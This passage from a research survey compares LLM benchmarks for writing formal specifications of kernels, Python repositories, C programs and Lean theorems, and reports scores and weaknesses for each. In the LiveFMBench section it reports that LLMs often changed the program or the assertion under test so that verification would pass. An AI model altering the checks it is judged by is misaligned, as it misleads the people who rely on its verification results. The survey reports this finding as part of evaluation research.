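An operating-system kernel is easier to specify than a distributed database because the specification can describe each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) as a single step. *OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 245 tasks built from 49 system calls of Hyperkernel, a research kernel designed for automatic verification. Each prompt is 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long and includes the verification assumptions, the available data structures, worked examples, a description of one call, and C code for that call, which may contain bugs.

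The LLM writes a Python function that takes the kernel's state and the call's arguments, and returns a condition and a new state. If the condition is false, the state must stay the same. A precondition in a contest problem, by contrast, leaves the behavior on invalid inputs unspecified. Untrusted programs can call a kernel, so its specification must also cover bad arguments.

Li and colleagues judge the answer by running the verifier on several versions of the kernel with known bugs, using the LLM's specification and then an expert's for each version. The results must agree for every version. This is a strong test because the verifier compares the code and the specification for all states and arguments, not just a few examples.

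The best of twelve LLMs, Doubao-1.5-pro, solved 55.1% of the tasks. Without worked examples, every LLM scored zero. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) tested newer LLMs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7%. Its score rose to 96.7% when they added a 519-line guide to the project's conventions.

One of these conventions is that the tables for ordinary memory store page numbers, while those for hardware devices store byte addresses. Claude had used the formula for ordinary memory in both cases. An engineer on the project would know this convention, but general reasoning would not reveal it. But Chang and Li derived the guide from the expert specifications for the same 49 calls, so the 96.7% result does not predict how well Claude would specify a kernel whose conventions nobody has written down.

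It can also be hard to tell why a specification failed. In one of Chang and Li's examples, the original condition for sending a message to a process was "the process has no chosen sender, or the chosen sender is the current process". They call this wrong and correct it to "if the process has a chosen sender, it is the current process". The two conditions are logically equivalent, so the error must have been somewhere else.

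OSVBench's main weakness is that all its tasks come from one kernel, and each system call appears in five tasks with different bugs in the code. An LLM that doesn't understand a call can therefore fail five times for the same reason.

### From functions to repositories

The repository-level half of CodeSpecBench uses 500 reported issues from 12 large Python projects. An LLM receives an issue and the relevant code, and writes preconditions and postconditions for the functions that the fix changed. Chen and colleagues insert these conditions as checks around the functions and run tests on the project. The specification must accept all the behaviour these tests trigger in the fixed version and reject the faulty behaviour in the old one.

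This comes closest to directly measuring how much performance drops as the code gets larger, because the same LLMs also wrote specifications for the LeetCode functions in the other half of the benchmark. Each cell gives the result for functions, then for repositories.

| LLM | Accepts all it should | Rejects all it should | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0% → 37.4% | 46.0% → 57.2% | 40.5% → 20.2% |
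| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% → 30.8% | 52.8% → 53.0% | 46.2% → 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% → 19.6% | 59.7% → 45.8% | 47.0% → 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 18.8% | 52.4% → 58.6% | 40.2% → 8.6% |

Most of the loss came from specifications that rejected correct behaviour. Many failed to resolve references to other parts of the project, and others described one implementation too closely. Rejecting bad behaviour did not become consistently harder. This is probably because the issue often describes the bug and each task has only about three tests that trigger it, compared with about 118 cases to reject for each LeetCode function.

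The drop therefore can't be due to scale alone. The repository tasks come from a different source, their prompts are almost 40 times as long, and their tests are different. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers could ask an LLM to specify the same function once on its own and once as part of its repository.

### Specifications from existing code and tests

Some software already contains statements about what it should do. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 630 C programs that contain such statements as assertions, 270 from older collections and 360 from a 2025 verification competition. The LLM receives a program with an assertion and adds the conditions that the verifier Frama-C needs to prove it. Its most common mistakes are in the loop invariants, the conditions that must hold each time a loop repeats.

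This mechanically checks whether the added conditions are strong enough, but someone else has already chosen the property. LLMs also changed the program or the assertion in many of their answers. Excluding those answers lowered the success rates by about a fifth. On the newer programs, DeepSeek-R1's first-attempt success rate fell from 20.2% to 15.7%, and Llama 3.3's fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

Not every change was cheating. One program asserts that all elements of an array are zero. An LLM rewrote the assertion so that element i could be 1 if i divided by 65,536, rounded down, was more than 250. In that program i is always below 100,000, so the exception never applies and the new assertion is equivalent to the original, though Xu and colleagues call it weaker. The change only reduces the reasoning the verifier has to do.

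LiveFMBench's main weakness as a test of system specifications is that it excludes concurrent programs, which Xu and colleagues' verification setup did not support. Its newer programs are also more complex than its older ones, so lower scores on the newer programs are not enough to show that the LLMs had memorized the older ones.

Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *FVSpec*, start from property-based tests, which check a general rule on randomly generated inputs. A typical rule is that a sorting function returns a sorted rearrangement of its input. They collected 7,413 distinct tests from 497 Python repositories. (Galois' earlier abstract for the same project, also titled *FVSpec*, gives 11,039.) An LLM-based agent translated 2,623 of the 7,413 tests into Lean, often in several versions, which produced 9,415 tasks.

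The LLMs under evaluation only prove the resulting theorems, and Lean checks the proofs. On average, three LLMs from spring 2026 succeeded on 70% of a sample of easy tasks and 49% of a sample of hard ones. The translation is more relevant to specification writing than these scores. It replaces databases, queues and clocks with operations that have no defined behaviour, so the theorem must hold however they behave. That works for some properties, but a requirement such as "responds within 100 milliseconds" loses its meaning because the clock no longer measures time.

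The main weakness is the lack of a reliable check on the translation. One test uses a collection of public alerts, where a new alert replaces any earlier one with the same reference and a cancellation deletes one. The agent had not seen this code, so it modelled the collection as a list that only grows. Its theorem was true but did not describe the real collection. The theorem still scored 0.75 out of 1 for structural similarity, above the median of 0.65. Dougherty and colleagues note that one part of this score is given full marks whenever the pipeline finds no supporting code, which happened for 40% of the tasks.

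### What carries over from contest problems

Fixed types work for a kernel, where the project already defines the state variables. TLA+-Bench's naming failures also show why an agent needs to know the names the evaluator will use. But fixing all the variables for a distributed system would give away much of the answer, because choosing them is part of deciding how much detail to include. SysMoBench leaves that choice to the agent, but then has to rely on an LLM to match the names.

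Benchmarks for whole systems still need cases to accept and cases to reject, but these have to come from different sources than for single functions. Behaviour to accept can come from recorded runs and fixed versions of the code, and behaviour to reject from old versions with known bugs. Collecting these takes more work than downloading hacks. Adding etcd Raft to SysMoBench took one researcher four days, and logging takes most of the effort in adding a system. Benchmark designers could also create cases to reject by altering recorded runs, for example by deleting the step that releases a lock so that two threads appear to hold it. But distributed systems often allow several orders of events, so some altered runs would still be correct.

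Running the specification still works well for Python systems, because the checks can run inside the real project. A model checker can run a TLA+ specification, but the number of states limits how large a system it can check. The lock's variables have 32 possible combinations of values with two threads and about two million with ten. Checking liveness properties also requires searching through possible infinite behaviours, so running the specification on recorded cases cannot establish them.

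Feedback from a verifier remains useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25.8% of LiveFMBench's newer programs with five independent attempts and 57.5% with five rounds of feedback. But a failed check is harder to understand in a large system. Chang and Li point out that a counterexample from the solver may be a set of raw numbers, which the agent must translate into processes and memory pages.

The evidence is mixed on whether this makes errors of meaning harder to repair. When Li and colleagues gave two older LLMs the errors the verifier had reported, GPT-4o repaired 16% of its syntax errors and 12% of its errors of meaning in the first round, while DeepSeek-Chat repaired 9% and 15%. A second round repaired at most about 6% of the remaining errors of either type.
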